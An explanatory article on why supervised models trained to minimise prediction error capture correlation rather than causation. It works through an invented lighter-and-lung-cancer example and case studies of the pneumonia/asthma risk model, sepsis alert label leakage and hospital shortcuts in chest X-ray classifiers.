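# When supervised learning predicts well but answers the wrong question: correlation, causation and decisions

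## What minimising prediction error gives, and what a decision needs

Supervised learning fits a model to examples whose outcomes are already known, so that it can predict the outcomes of new examples. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. People with a good predictor often also want to learn from it why the outcome happens, or what they could do to change it. Lipton (2016) described the problem with this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, using the example of medical research that follows patients over time. The researchers may hope to find causal associations, such as the one between smoking and cancer, but most supervised models are trained simply to minimise error, "a feat that might be achieved in a purely correlative fashion". The 2018 version of the paper adds that the researchers want causal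 associations because these "can guide interventions".

Two quantities correlate when knowing one helps predict the other. One causes the other when changing the first would change the second. Any stable correlation is useful for prediction, whatever its source, but only some help a person who wants to change the outcome.

### From records to predictions

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate which patients will die within thirty days of admission, and it has records of 10,000 past patients. Each record contains inputs X (age, blood pressure, earlier diagnoses) and a label Y, the recorded quantity the model has to predict, which is 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, a handful in a simple linear model and billions in a large neural network. Training starts with arbitrary values for those numbers and computes a prediction f(X)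 for each patient. A loss function then measures, as a single number, how far the predictions are from the labels. A common choice is squared error, the average of (Y − f(X))² over all the patients. The training program shifts the adjustable numbers in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats the process until the loss stops falling.

A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its examples, so engineers keep back a random part of the records, the held-out test set, and measure the error on it after training. For models that output probabilities, they often also report AUC and calibration. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20%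 chance of death die. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every predicted probability leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the calibration much worse. A model that predicts the hospital's average death rate for every patient is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026) make this second point about weather forecasting in *Everything Is Prediction*, noting that a forecast that only repeats the long-run climate average is perfectly calibrated but useless.

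Which predictions make the squared error as small as it can be? Consider 100 patients whose recorded inputs are identical, 8 of whom died. The model has to give all 100 of them the same number p, because nothing in the inputs tells them apart. Their average squared error is 0.08(1 − p)² + 0.92p². That comes to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and to 0.08 at p = 0, and it reaches its lowest value, 0.0736, at p = 0.08, which is the share of the group who died. The general result follows from splitting the expected error for people with inputs x into two parts:

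E[(Y − f(x))² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − f(x))²

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among cases where". The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among people with inputs x, and the choice of f doesn't affect it. The second term is zero exactly when f(x) equals E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among people with those inputs. A model trained on squared error approximates this conditional average. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a paper on explaining model predictions, state the result as a lemma and add that cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, has the same minimiser. Some other losses lead to other summaries. If the loss only counts wrong answers, for instance, the best prediction is the most probable label (Simeone, 2017, *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*). That label is still a summary of outcomes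 among people who happened to have those inputs.

More examples and a larger model can bring f closer to the conditional average, which shrinks the second term, but they change neither the first term nor the target. Adding input variables does change the target, because it changes which people count as alike. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example with data from Portuguese schools. A straight line that predicts a pupil's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, from the Portuguese grade alone has a squared error of 16.0 on the test set, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with an extra 0.77 of a point in mathematics. A three-layer neural network that uses all the recorded attributes cuts the error to 8.9. The network predicts much better, but a headteacher still can't use it to find out whether extra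 Portuguese lessons would raise mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that scientists can properly use such models to learn about the world as well as to forecast, but that without additional assumptions they learn only about associations.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Statisticians use potential outcomes to state the headteacher's question exactly. Let T be 1 for people who receive some action (a drug, a lesson, a phone call) and 0 for people who do not. Y(1) is the outcome a given person would have with the action, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody observes because each person either receives the action or does not. Researchers can hope to estimate an average instead. The benefit of an action, also known as its treatment effect, is the average difference it makes for people with given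 characteristics: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. When Y is something bad, such as death, a helpful treatment makes this number negative, and the benefit is the size of the reduction.

Risk is the probability of a bad outcome for people with given characteristics, and it can depend on the care they receive. A model trained on hospital records estimates E[Y | X = x], the risk under the care such people usually received. A doctor deciding whether to treat may need E[Y(0) | X = x], the risk without treatment. Even the risk without treatment doesn't measure the benefit of treatment, since a patient with an untreatable disease has a high risk but nothing to gain.

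A second notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among people in whom X happens to be x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average outcome if somebody set X to x. As Martin and Haufe explain it, the do-operation replaces whatever normally determines X with a fixed value, so that it cuts X off from its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system as it was. For a yes-or-no action, E[Y | do(T = 1)] is the same quantity as E[Y(1)]. A little algebra shows how far seeing and setting can differ:

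E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1] + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0])

The left side is the difference between the two groups in the records, which is the only difference a predictive model with T as its input can learn. The first term on the right is the average effect on the people who received the action. The bracket is the difference that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had received the action. A confounder (a common cause of T and Y) can make the bracket large, so that T and Y correlate even if neither affects the other.

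In a randomised trial, an experimenter assigns the action by chance, so the two groups differ only by luck. The bracketed term then averages to zero, and the experimenter can attribute the remaining difference to the action. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) treats such trials as the gold standard for estimating effects but lists serious limits. A trial measures an average effect in a population under one specific protocol, and ethics, time or cost rule out trials for many clinical questions. Researchers must then rely on ordinary records and assumptions about what caused what.

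### Lighters and lung cancer

In an invented example, a town has 10,000 inhabitants, of whom 3,000 smoke. Most smokers and a few non-smokers carry a cigarette lighter. Smoking causes lung cancer, but carrying a lighter does not.

| Group | People | Lung cancer cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with a lighter | 2,400 | 240 | 10% |
| Smokers without a lighter | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Non-smokers with a lighter | 700 | 7 | 1% |
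| Non-smokers without a lighter | 6,300 | 63 | 1% |

Suppose the records show who carries a lighter and who developed cancer, but not who smokes. The best possible model predicts a risk of 8.0% for lighter carriers (247 cases among 3,100 people) and 1.8% for everybody else (123 among 6,900). Both figures are correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its AUC is 0.69 and its squared error is 0.0348. Without the lighter, the model would predict the town's average of 3.7% for everybody and its squared error would rise to 0.0356, so leaving the lighter out would be a mistake by the standard of the training objective.

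A health officer sees the 8.0% and the 1.8% and confiscates all 3,100 lighters. This prevents no cancers, because the smokers buy matches and keep smoking. It would prevent about 192 if the difference were an effect of lighters. Y(1) and Y(0) are equal for every inhabitant, so the average risk in the town is 3.7% whether everyone has a lighter or no one does. In the equation above, the effect term is zero and the bracket accounts for the entire gap of 6.2 percentage points.

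If the records include smoking, the best model's predictions depend on smoking alone, because the risk is 10% among smokers and 1% among non-smokers whether or not they have a lighter. Its AUC rises to 0.77. An analyst can also work out what confiscation would do by weighting the risk within each group by that group's share of the town. This gives 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7% both with lighters and without them, so confiscation would not change the risk. The calculation is right because smoking is stipulated to be the only confounder in the town. With real records, the analyst would have to argue that there are no other confounders.

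In real data, confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, which is worse than inventing one. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) goes through a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of its patients and a small puncture in 83%, so a model with the treatment as its only input would favour the puncture. But doctors had used open surgery on 77% of the patients with large stones and only 24% of those with small ones, and large stones are harder to treat. Surgery succeeded more often both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Weighting these rates by the shares of small and large stones among all 700 patients, as with the lighters, gives 83% for surgery and 78% for the puncture. This adjustment also assumes that stone size was the only confounder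 that mattered.

Recording more inputs is not always the remedy. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. An extra input can also create a misleading association. In an example from Martin and Haufe, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, despite instructions not to. Diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast both raise the reading, but the breakfast does not affect whether the patient has diabetes. In a model with both inputs, a bigger breakfast lowers the predicted probability of diabetes, because it accounts for part of a high reading. With the numbers in their example, a patient with a reading of 125 has a probability of about 91% after a carbohydrate intake of 25, and about 0.3% after an intake of 75. These predictions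 are sound, but they are no reason to advise patients to eat more carbohydrates.

The held-out test does not catch the health officer's mistake because lighters and smoking go together in the test set just as they do in the training set. Engineers usually make the two sets, as Lipton notes, by splitting one collection of examples at random, so the 8.0% and 1.8% cancer rates turn up again and the model passes. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a similar example. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a dataset, a classifier that labels every orange object a basketball will also score well on the held-out images. To expose the error in the town, somebody would have to break the link between smoking and lighters, for instance by taking the lighters from a random half of the 3,100 carriers. The model would predict about 28 cancers among the 1,550 people who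 lost their lighters, but doctors would eventually count about 124, roughly as many as in the half who kept theirs.

A bigger model does not help either. Suppose a second town has the same counts of lighters and cancers, but there fumes from the lighter fuel cause the extra cancers and smoking is harmless. Without a column for smoking, the two towns' records are identical, yet confiscating lighters prevents about 192 cases in the second town and none in the first. Any program that works from the records alone must give the same answer for both towns, so it is wrong about at least one. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) makes the general argument that different causal processes can produce the same observed data and yet respond differently to an intervention. Xia (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, reports a proof that this limit applies to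 neural networks too, however large and expressive, even though they can approximate practically any function. The missing information has to come from outside the records, either as knowledge of what causes what or from an experiment. Some researchers now build models that use such knowledge to estimate outcomes under another treatment.

The lighter model is still useful to a hospital estimating how many cancer beds it will need, or to a life insurer setting premiums, because neither is trying to change who gets cancer. The insurer's predictions could become less accurate, though, if customers learned about the model and stopped carrying lighters. Polson and colleagues defend prediction as the basic object of statistical inference, but they explicitly exclude causal questions, which accuracy on held-out data cannot settle. Associations can also lead to causal knowledge. Lipton mentions that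 a simple regression might reveal the link between thalidomide and birth defects, which would give scientists a hypothesis to test.

### Where the gap gets in

A correlation can stand in for something else unnoticed at several points in a working system. A model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the model is meant to detect. Mesinovic and colleagues mention the characteristics of equipment and the practices of particular institutions. Developers may also train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one they care about, such as the cost of care in place of the degree of illness. Labels taken from medical records also reflect the treatment patients received, which is how one pneumonia model came to rate patients with asthma as low-risk. An organisation that treats people in order of risk may pass over those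 its help would benefit most. Finally, once doctors, teachers or judges act on a model's predictions, the outcomes that follow depend partly on the model, and the relationships in the old records may no longer hold.

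## Pneumonia and asthma: a risk model that learned the effect of treatment

The pneumonia model came out of a mid-1990s project by researchers in Pittsburgh and elsewhere to reduce hospital admissions for the disease. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, and the researchers believed many of these patients could have recovered safely at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule-based decision support models*, described the aim as defining a group for whom outpatient treatment is appropriate and safe. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death from the findings at the first examination, treat the low-risk patients at home and admit the rest.

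*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 features, including age, existing diseases, blood tests and X-ray findings, and about 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Because doctors would use the predictions to choose which patients to send home, the main measure was the death rate among patients predicted to survive. All eight models performed about equally well, and among the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% died.

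But every patient in these records received hospital care, and the decision was about care at home. If Y(1) is the outcome in hospital and Y(0) the outcome at home, the records give an estimate of E[Y(1) | X = x], while safely sending somebody home requires a low E[Y(0) | X = x]. Cooper and colleagues stated that they were assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They considered it unethical to test this by sending patients home at random, because some severely ill people would have missed hospital care. They suggested that a later trial could instead randomise which doctors saw the predictions.

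### The asthma rule

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. On the 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. The team had planned to run a clinical trial of machine-learning predictions, and the neural network was a strong candidate for it.

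Another program in the project produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers showed the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but, after some thought, said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This prompt, aggressive treatment could bring their death rate below that of other patients.

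A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk might have led doctors to send them home without the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned this pattern too, since it was the more accurate model. They could have removed the pattern by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, dropping the asthma feature, or changing the recorded outcomes of asthmatics to deaths. But they worried because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive care for pneumonia and so might also have looked safe to send home. The team therefore kept the neural network out of the trial and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

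This caution carried its own risk, because a model that ranks patients less accurately can also lead doctors to send the wrong people home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, argued that even small improvements in prediction are likely to improve care significantly because the disease is so common. Their data came from 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Including patients who stayed at home helps, but a model that predicts the outcome under whichever care each person received can still give a low risk score to people who did well because they were treated well.

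### How a correct prediction could kill

The mechanism is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose 95% of asthmatics with pneumonia get intensive care and 5% of those die. The remaining 5% of asthmatics miss out on it, and 25% of them die. The death rate among all asthmatics in the records is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

Among other pneumonia patients it is 11%. A model trained on these records predicts 6% for an asthmatic and 11% for any other patient. Both predictions are accurate on a held-out test set, because doctors treated the test patients the same way as the training patients.

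Now the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. All the asthmatics go home without intensive care, and their death rate rises from 6% to 25%. The model's estimate of their risk under the usual care was correct, but the hospital used it as if it were their risk without that care.

The example assumes that the few asthmatics who missed intensive care were otherwise like the other asthmatics. In a real hospital they would probably be the milder cases, so their death rate would understate the danger to the others. The example's figures also make the pattern much stronger than it really was.

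### Making the pattern visible

Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, with a method that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The log odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A risk of 10% has log odds of about −2.2, and adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Logistic regression has the same form but restricts every f to a straight line. In an additive model the curves can bend and jump, and a doctor can inspect each one as a graph. The researchers also let the model include ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer together, for a total of 56 terms.

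This model had an AUC of about 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. The differences are small, but the readable model was no less accurate on these data than the last two methods, which are more opaque. Its asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. An expert could set the term to zero, or redraw its graph so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the model's overall level of risk roughly unchanged.

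The graphs also showed patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues again suspected that early and aggressive care was the reason. The old rule-based program had found no such rule about chest pain, so nobody had asked the doctors about it.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of these effects in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. After adjusting for the other features, they found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. A 20% reduction in the odds lowers an 11% risk to about 9%. In the 2015 model, being under 50 lowered the score by about as much. A difference of that size could change the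 decision for patients near the cut-off, though few hospitals would send every asthmatic home because of it.

The 2025 figures come from the same collection of 1980s hospital records that Cooper and colleagues used in 1997, so they are not independent confirmation. The 1997 list of features includes pleuritic chest pain, which is apparently what later papers call a history of chest pain. This is a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself often causes. It may well bring people to hospital sooner, but it isn't a long-standing condition that would mark them out for special care, as asthma does.

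### Sodium and creatinine in intensive care

Lengerich and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in three datasets of intensive care records, spanning three decades at one Boston hospital system. The largest contains 76,540 hospitalisations. They fitted additive models and automatically searched the curves for sudden jumps and for humps, where a rising curve begins to fall. To find jumps, they compared how well the curve fitted the data with the jump and with a straight slope in its place. They ignored valleys, because a valley usually marks a healthy range with danger on both sides. A hump is harder to explain biologically, because it means patients with more extreme readings die less often.

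In all three datasets, the risk of death rose when blood sodium exceeded the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, as doctors would expect. But the risk began to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment records in the newest dataset show that patients above 150 received more water and electrolytes. A program that prioritized patients with the highest predicted risk could therefore divert treatment from severe cases to milder ones.

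Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the newest dataset, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and dropped sharply at severe levels. Doctors' use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. The reversal was stronger than in the previous dataset, and Lengerich and colleagues think more effective treatment is the reason. Some other oddities faded over the same decades, including a steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney trouble, which had mostly flattened by the 2010s.

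The researchers could show that treatment increased around the sodium and creatinine levels at which risk fell. This is better evidence than they had for asthma, where they relied only on the doctors' explanation, but it is still an association. Very high creatinine can also come from long-standing kidney disease that doctors already have under control, while a moderate rise may be part of a sudden collapse, and this could explain the difference in risk. There are also few patients at the extremes. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to establish the causal links.

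### Was treatment really the reason?

The researchers foresaw that the neural network could endanger patients, and they kept it out of patient care, so nobody observed any such harm. People often tell the asthma story as though the harm had occurred.

The explanation is also less certain than it can sound. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went directly to intensive care. In Caruana's later account, the doctors said that this was probably what happened. Neither account gives the share of asthmatics or of other patients who went to intensive care.

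Another possible explanation is that the immune responses behind asthma also help the body fight infection. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suggest this in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of 2,469 people in intensive care with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 34.4% of the patients without asthma died, compared with 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, ventilation and many other diseases, the death rate with stable asthma was still 35% lower (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). Access to intensive care can't explain this gap, because everyone in the study was in intensive care.

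If they are right, some of the lower risk in the pneumonia data could be real protection. But the result is fragile, because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect and the researchers had no data on smoking or medication. Asthmatics may also have reached hospital sooner, as the doctors in Pittsburgh supposed. The 17 patients who were having an acute asthma attack did worse, with about four times the odds of dying in intensive care after adjustment. A feature that records only whether a patient has asthma doesn't distinguish patients having an attack from other asthmatics.

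Admission decisions could also produce the pattern. The 1997 records cover only hospital patients. If doctors regarded asthma as dangerous, they may have admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but sent home equally mild cases without asthma. The asthmatics in the records would then be less ill on average than the other patients, and would die less often even if treatment had no effect. The other 45 features would capture some of this difference in severity, but perhaps not all.

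The records can't distinguish between these explanations, much as they couldn't distinguish between the two towns in the lighter example. But the team in the 1990s didn't need to know which explanation was right to decide whether to deploy the network. If the doctors were right, deploying it could have killed people, and the team had no safe way to test that.

### The same model for an insurer

Caruana argues that whether a model is right to rate asthmatics as low-risk depends on how it is used. An insurance company setting prices, or deciding how much money to set aside for patients who will survive, needs to know how many will die under the care they will actually get. Removing the asthma pattern would make the model's predictions less accurate for that purpose. But a hospital that used the same predictions to decide who gets care would be making a dangerous mistake. In a later set of slides,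 *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unedited pneumonia model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

This seems right, but the insurer's forecast holds only while hospitals keep treating asthmatics as they did in the records. If hospitals started sending them home, the insurer's predictions would be badly wrong too. The insurer can usually assume current practice will continue because its own decisions don't change it, whereas the purpose of the hospital's model was to change who received hospital care.

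As Caruana notes, a model scores better on the test set if it predicts that asthma lowers risk, so editing out this prediction would normally lower its score, even if the edit made the model safer to use.

### Is editing by hand a sound repair?

Editing the model is better than leaving a known hazard in place, and it draws on medical knowledge that the records lack. It also works better than deleting the asthma feature before training. If developers delete asthma first, related features such as wheezing can absorb part of the pattern, which makes it harder to find. Caruana therefore advises them to keep troublesome features in, let the model become as biased as it can, and then edit the terms.

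It is hard to know what should replace the learned term. In the invented example, the model's asthma term would be about −0.66 relative to other patients, the difference in log odds between 6% and 11%. Setting it to zero gives asthmatics a predicted risk of 11%, but their risk without intensive care is 25%, which would need a term of about +0.99. Zeroing therefore corrects only 40% of the error in log odds, and a doctor who wanted to set the right value would have to get the 25% from outside the model. If Huang and colleagues' explanation is the main one, a large positive term would be wrong and would keep people in hospital unnecessarily.

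After an expert sets the asthma term to zero, asthma still affects the prediction through another feature. One of the 46 features in the pneumonia data is the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma is among the ten diseases counted. All the remaining terms still describe risk under the care that patients usually received. The edited score is therefore partly an estimate of risk with treatment and partly an expert's guess about risk without it. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves causally and say that adding causal analysis would be very useful but difficult. Researchers have since developed formal methods for estimating risk without treatment, but these also require assumptions.

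A trial like the one Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 would be a fairer test of an edited model than any held-out dataset. Researchers would give the model's predictions to some doctors but not others, then compare deaths, serious complications and the number of patients treated at home. This would test the decisions doctors make with the model, so it could detect a bad edit if enough of the patients it affected took part.

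Editing also depends on somebody noticing that a term looks wrong. The team noticed the asthma rule because its sign was the opposite of what any doctor would expect, and the automated search for humps relies on similar reversals. But treatment can hide a risk without reversing it. Suppose that intensive care in the invented example were less effective, so that 11% of the asthmatics who received it died instead of 5%. The death rate among all asthmatics would be 11.7%, slightly above the 11% for other patients. The graph would show asthma as a plausible, minor risk factor, and an expert would probably leave it alone, even though an asthmatic sent home would still have a 25% chance of dying.

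## Sepsis alerts and chest X-rays: detecting disease from signs of care

In the pneumonia records, treatment changed the outcomes the model had to predict. Treatment can also be among a model's inputs. When doctors suspect a disease, they order tests, start drugs and insert tubes, which then appear in the patient's record or on the next X-ray. These actions predict the disease well because doctors' suspicions are often right. But a model that relies on them can only flag disease that doctors already suspect.

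Take an invented example about collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest and shows up on X-rays. Suppose a test set has 100 images of collapsed lungs, 80 of them with a drain, and 1,000 other images, 20 of which show a drain that doctors inserted for some other reason. A program ignores the lungs and gives every image with a drain a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0. If we pick one image of each kind at random, the program ranks them correctly when the collapsed lung has a drain and the other image doesn't, which happens 78.4% of the time. Another 21.2% of pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUC is

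0.784 + ½ × 0.212 = 0.89

Among the images without a drain, every score is 0, so the AUC is 0.5, even though the overall result looks good. The program finds the 80 collapsed lungs that somebody has already treated and misses the 20 that may still need attention.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A reliable early warning of sepsis would be valuable. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early antibiotics and fluids are associated with better survival, but it is hard to recognise early. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, says that when a patient arrives with an infection, it can be hard to know whether to send them home with antibiotics or keep them in intensive care.

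Epic Systems sells medical record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using by 2021. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals later adopted. The first version was a logistic regression trained on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Every 15 or 20 minutes it used a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chose the score that triggered an alert. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

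Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores for 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

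Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had in effect built a model to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, although they sometimes miss it. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test at noon, then antibiotics at one o'clock, the test can count as an early sign of sepsis that is recorded as beginning at one. The Michigan researchers instead used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of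 sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

Epic disputed the conclusions. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's argument that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts. A low threshold would produce more false alarms, though Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The choice of threshold can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC doesn't depend on it.

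The 2021 figures also give a rough idea of which patients the model found. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics on time, meaning before onset or within three hours after it. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% had received them on time. So the model flagged about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated promptly but only about 21% of those whom doctors treated late or not at all. Hospitals would want an early warning system to do the reverse. One would expect this pattern if the scores depended on what doctors had already done, but it could also arise if doctors are slow mainly with unusual cases, which are harder for any model to detect.

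### Counting only the predictions made before treatment

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan study, tested for this dependence directly. It covered 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them involving sepsis, and recorded when doctors first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a measurement of lactate, which helps doctors judge how serious an infection is. The study treated the first of these orders as the moment when doctors began to suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Earlier evaluations had counted every prediction up to the time a patient met the criteria, so they credited the model with many alerts about patients whom doctors were already testing or treating.

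Each patient's score was the highest one the model had given by a certain point in the stay. The researchers moved that point earlier and recalculated the results:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

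The AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance, for predictions made before a blood culture. It was 0.61 for predictions made before fluids, almost the same as the 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues point out that doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so a culture reveals more about their thinking than fluids do. They call the general problem label leakage.

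Probably less than half of the fall came from the model's use of treatment signals, because there is also less data to work with earlier in a stay. The typical record of a patient with sepsis contained 79 laboratory and medication orders when the patient met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Under the same restriction on timing, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. Only the difference between the two drops, 0.06, suggests that the Epic model relied especially on orders.

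The figure of 0.47 may also understate the model's skill a little. The comparison seems to have used each patient's highest score, taken from the whole stay for patients without sepsis (typically about three and a half days) but only from the hours before the first order for patients with sepsis. A maximum over more scores tends to be higher, which could push the result below 0.5 even if the model has some skill. Even so, the first version could not pick out patients with sepsis before doctors began to act, which is what a hospital that bought it for early warning needed.

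### The same test with a chest drain

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a real version of the collapsed-lung problem. They found that a detector was less accurate on X-rays without a chest drain than on X-rays with one. Most people would want a detector mainly for the images without a drain, because an untreated collapsed lung can be an emergency that nobody has noticed.

This is the same test as the one with blood cultures. In both, researchers discard the cases in which treatment has begun and recalculate the score on the rest. For early warning, the AUC that matters is

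P(the patient with the disease scores higher | treatment has not begun)

Researchers can test a sepsis alert without signs of care by keeping only the predictions made before clinicians placed the first order. A chest X-ray captures a single moment, so they have to select images by what is visible in them.

In both versions of the test, accuracy could fall even if a model ignored drains and blood cultures completely, because untreated cases may be earlier or milder and therefore harder to detect. The test measures how well a model does where an early warning would be useful, but researchers need another method to find out why it does badly there. Kamran and colleagues used a comparison model without access to orders. With images, researchers can alter the suspected shortcut and see whether the prediction changes.

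Signs of care are good evidence for some purposes. A hospital counting last year's collapsed lungs can use chest drains to help identify them. The CDC's definition of sepsis for public health surveillance relies partly on whether patients had cultures taken and received antibiotics. An epidemiologist could use a model with an AUC of 0.87 over the whole stay to find past cases, and it wouldn't matter that the model found most of them after the doctors did.

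### Recognising the hospital

An X-ray also carries information about where and how it was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. On new images pooled from both hospitals, the pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.931. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

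A separate network identified which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and the hospital system alone was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well. In the combined data, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Consider random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. A program that uses only the hospital system, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, orders about 73% of these pairs correctly and ties on another 25%, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program on their test set.

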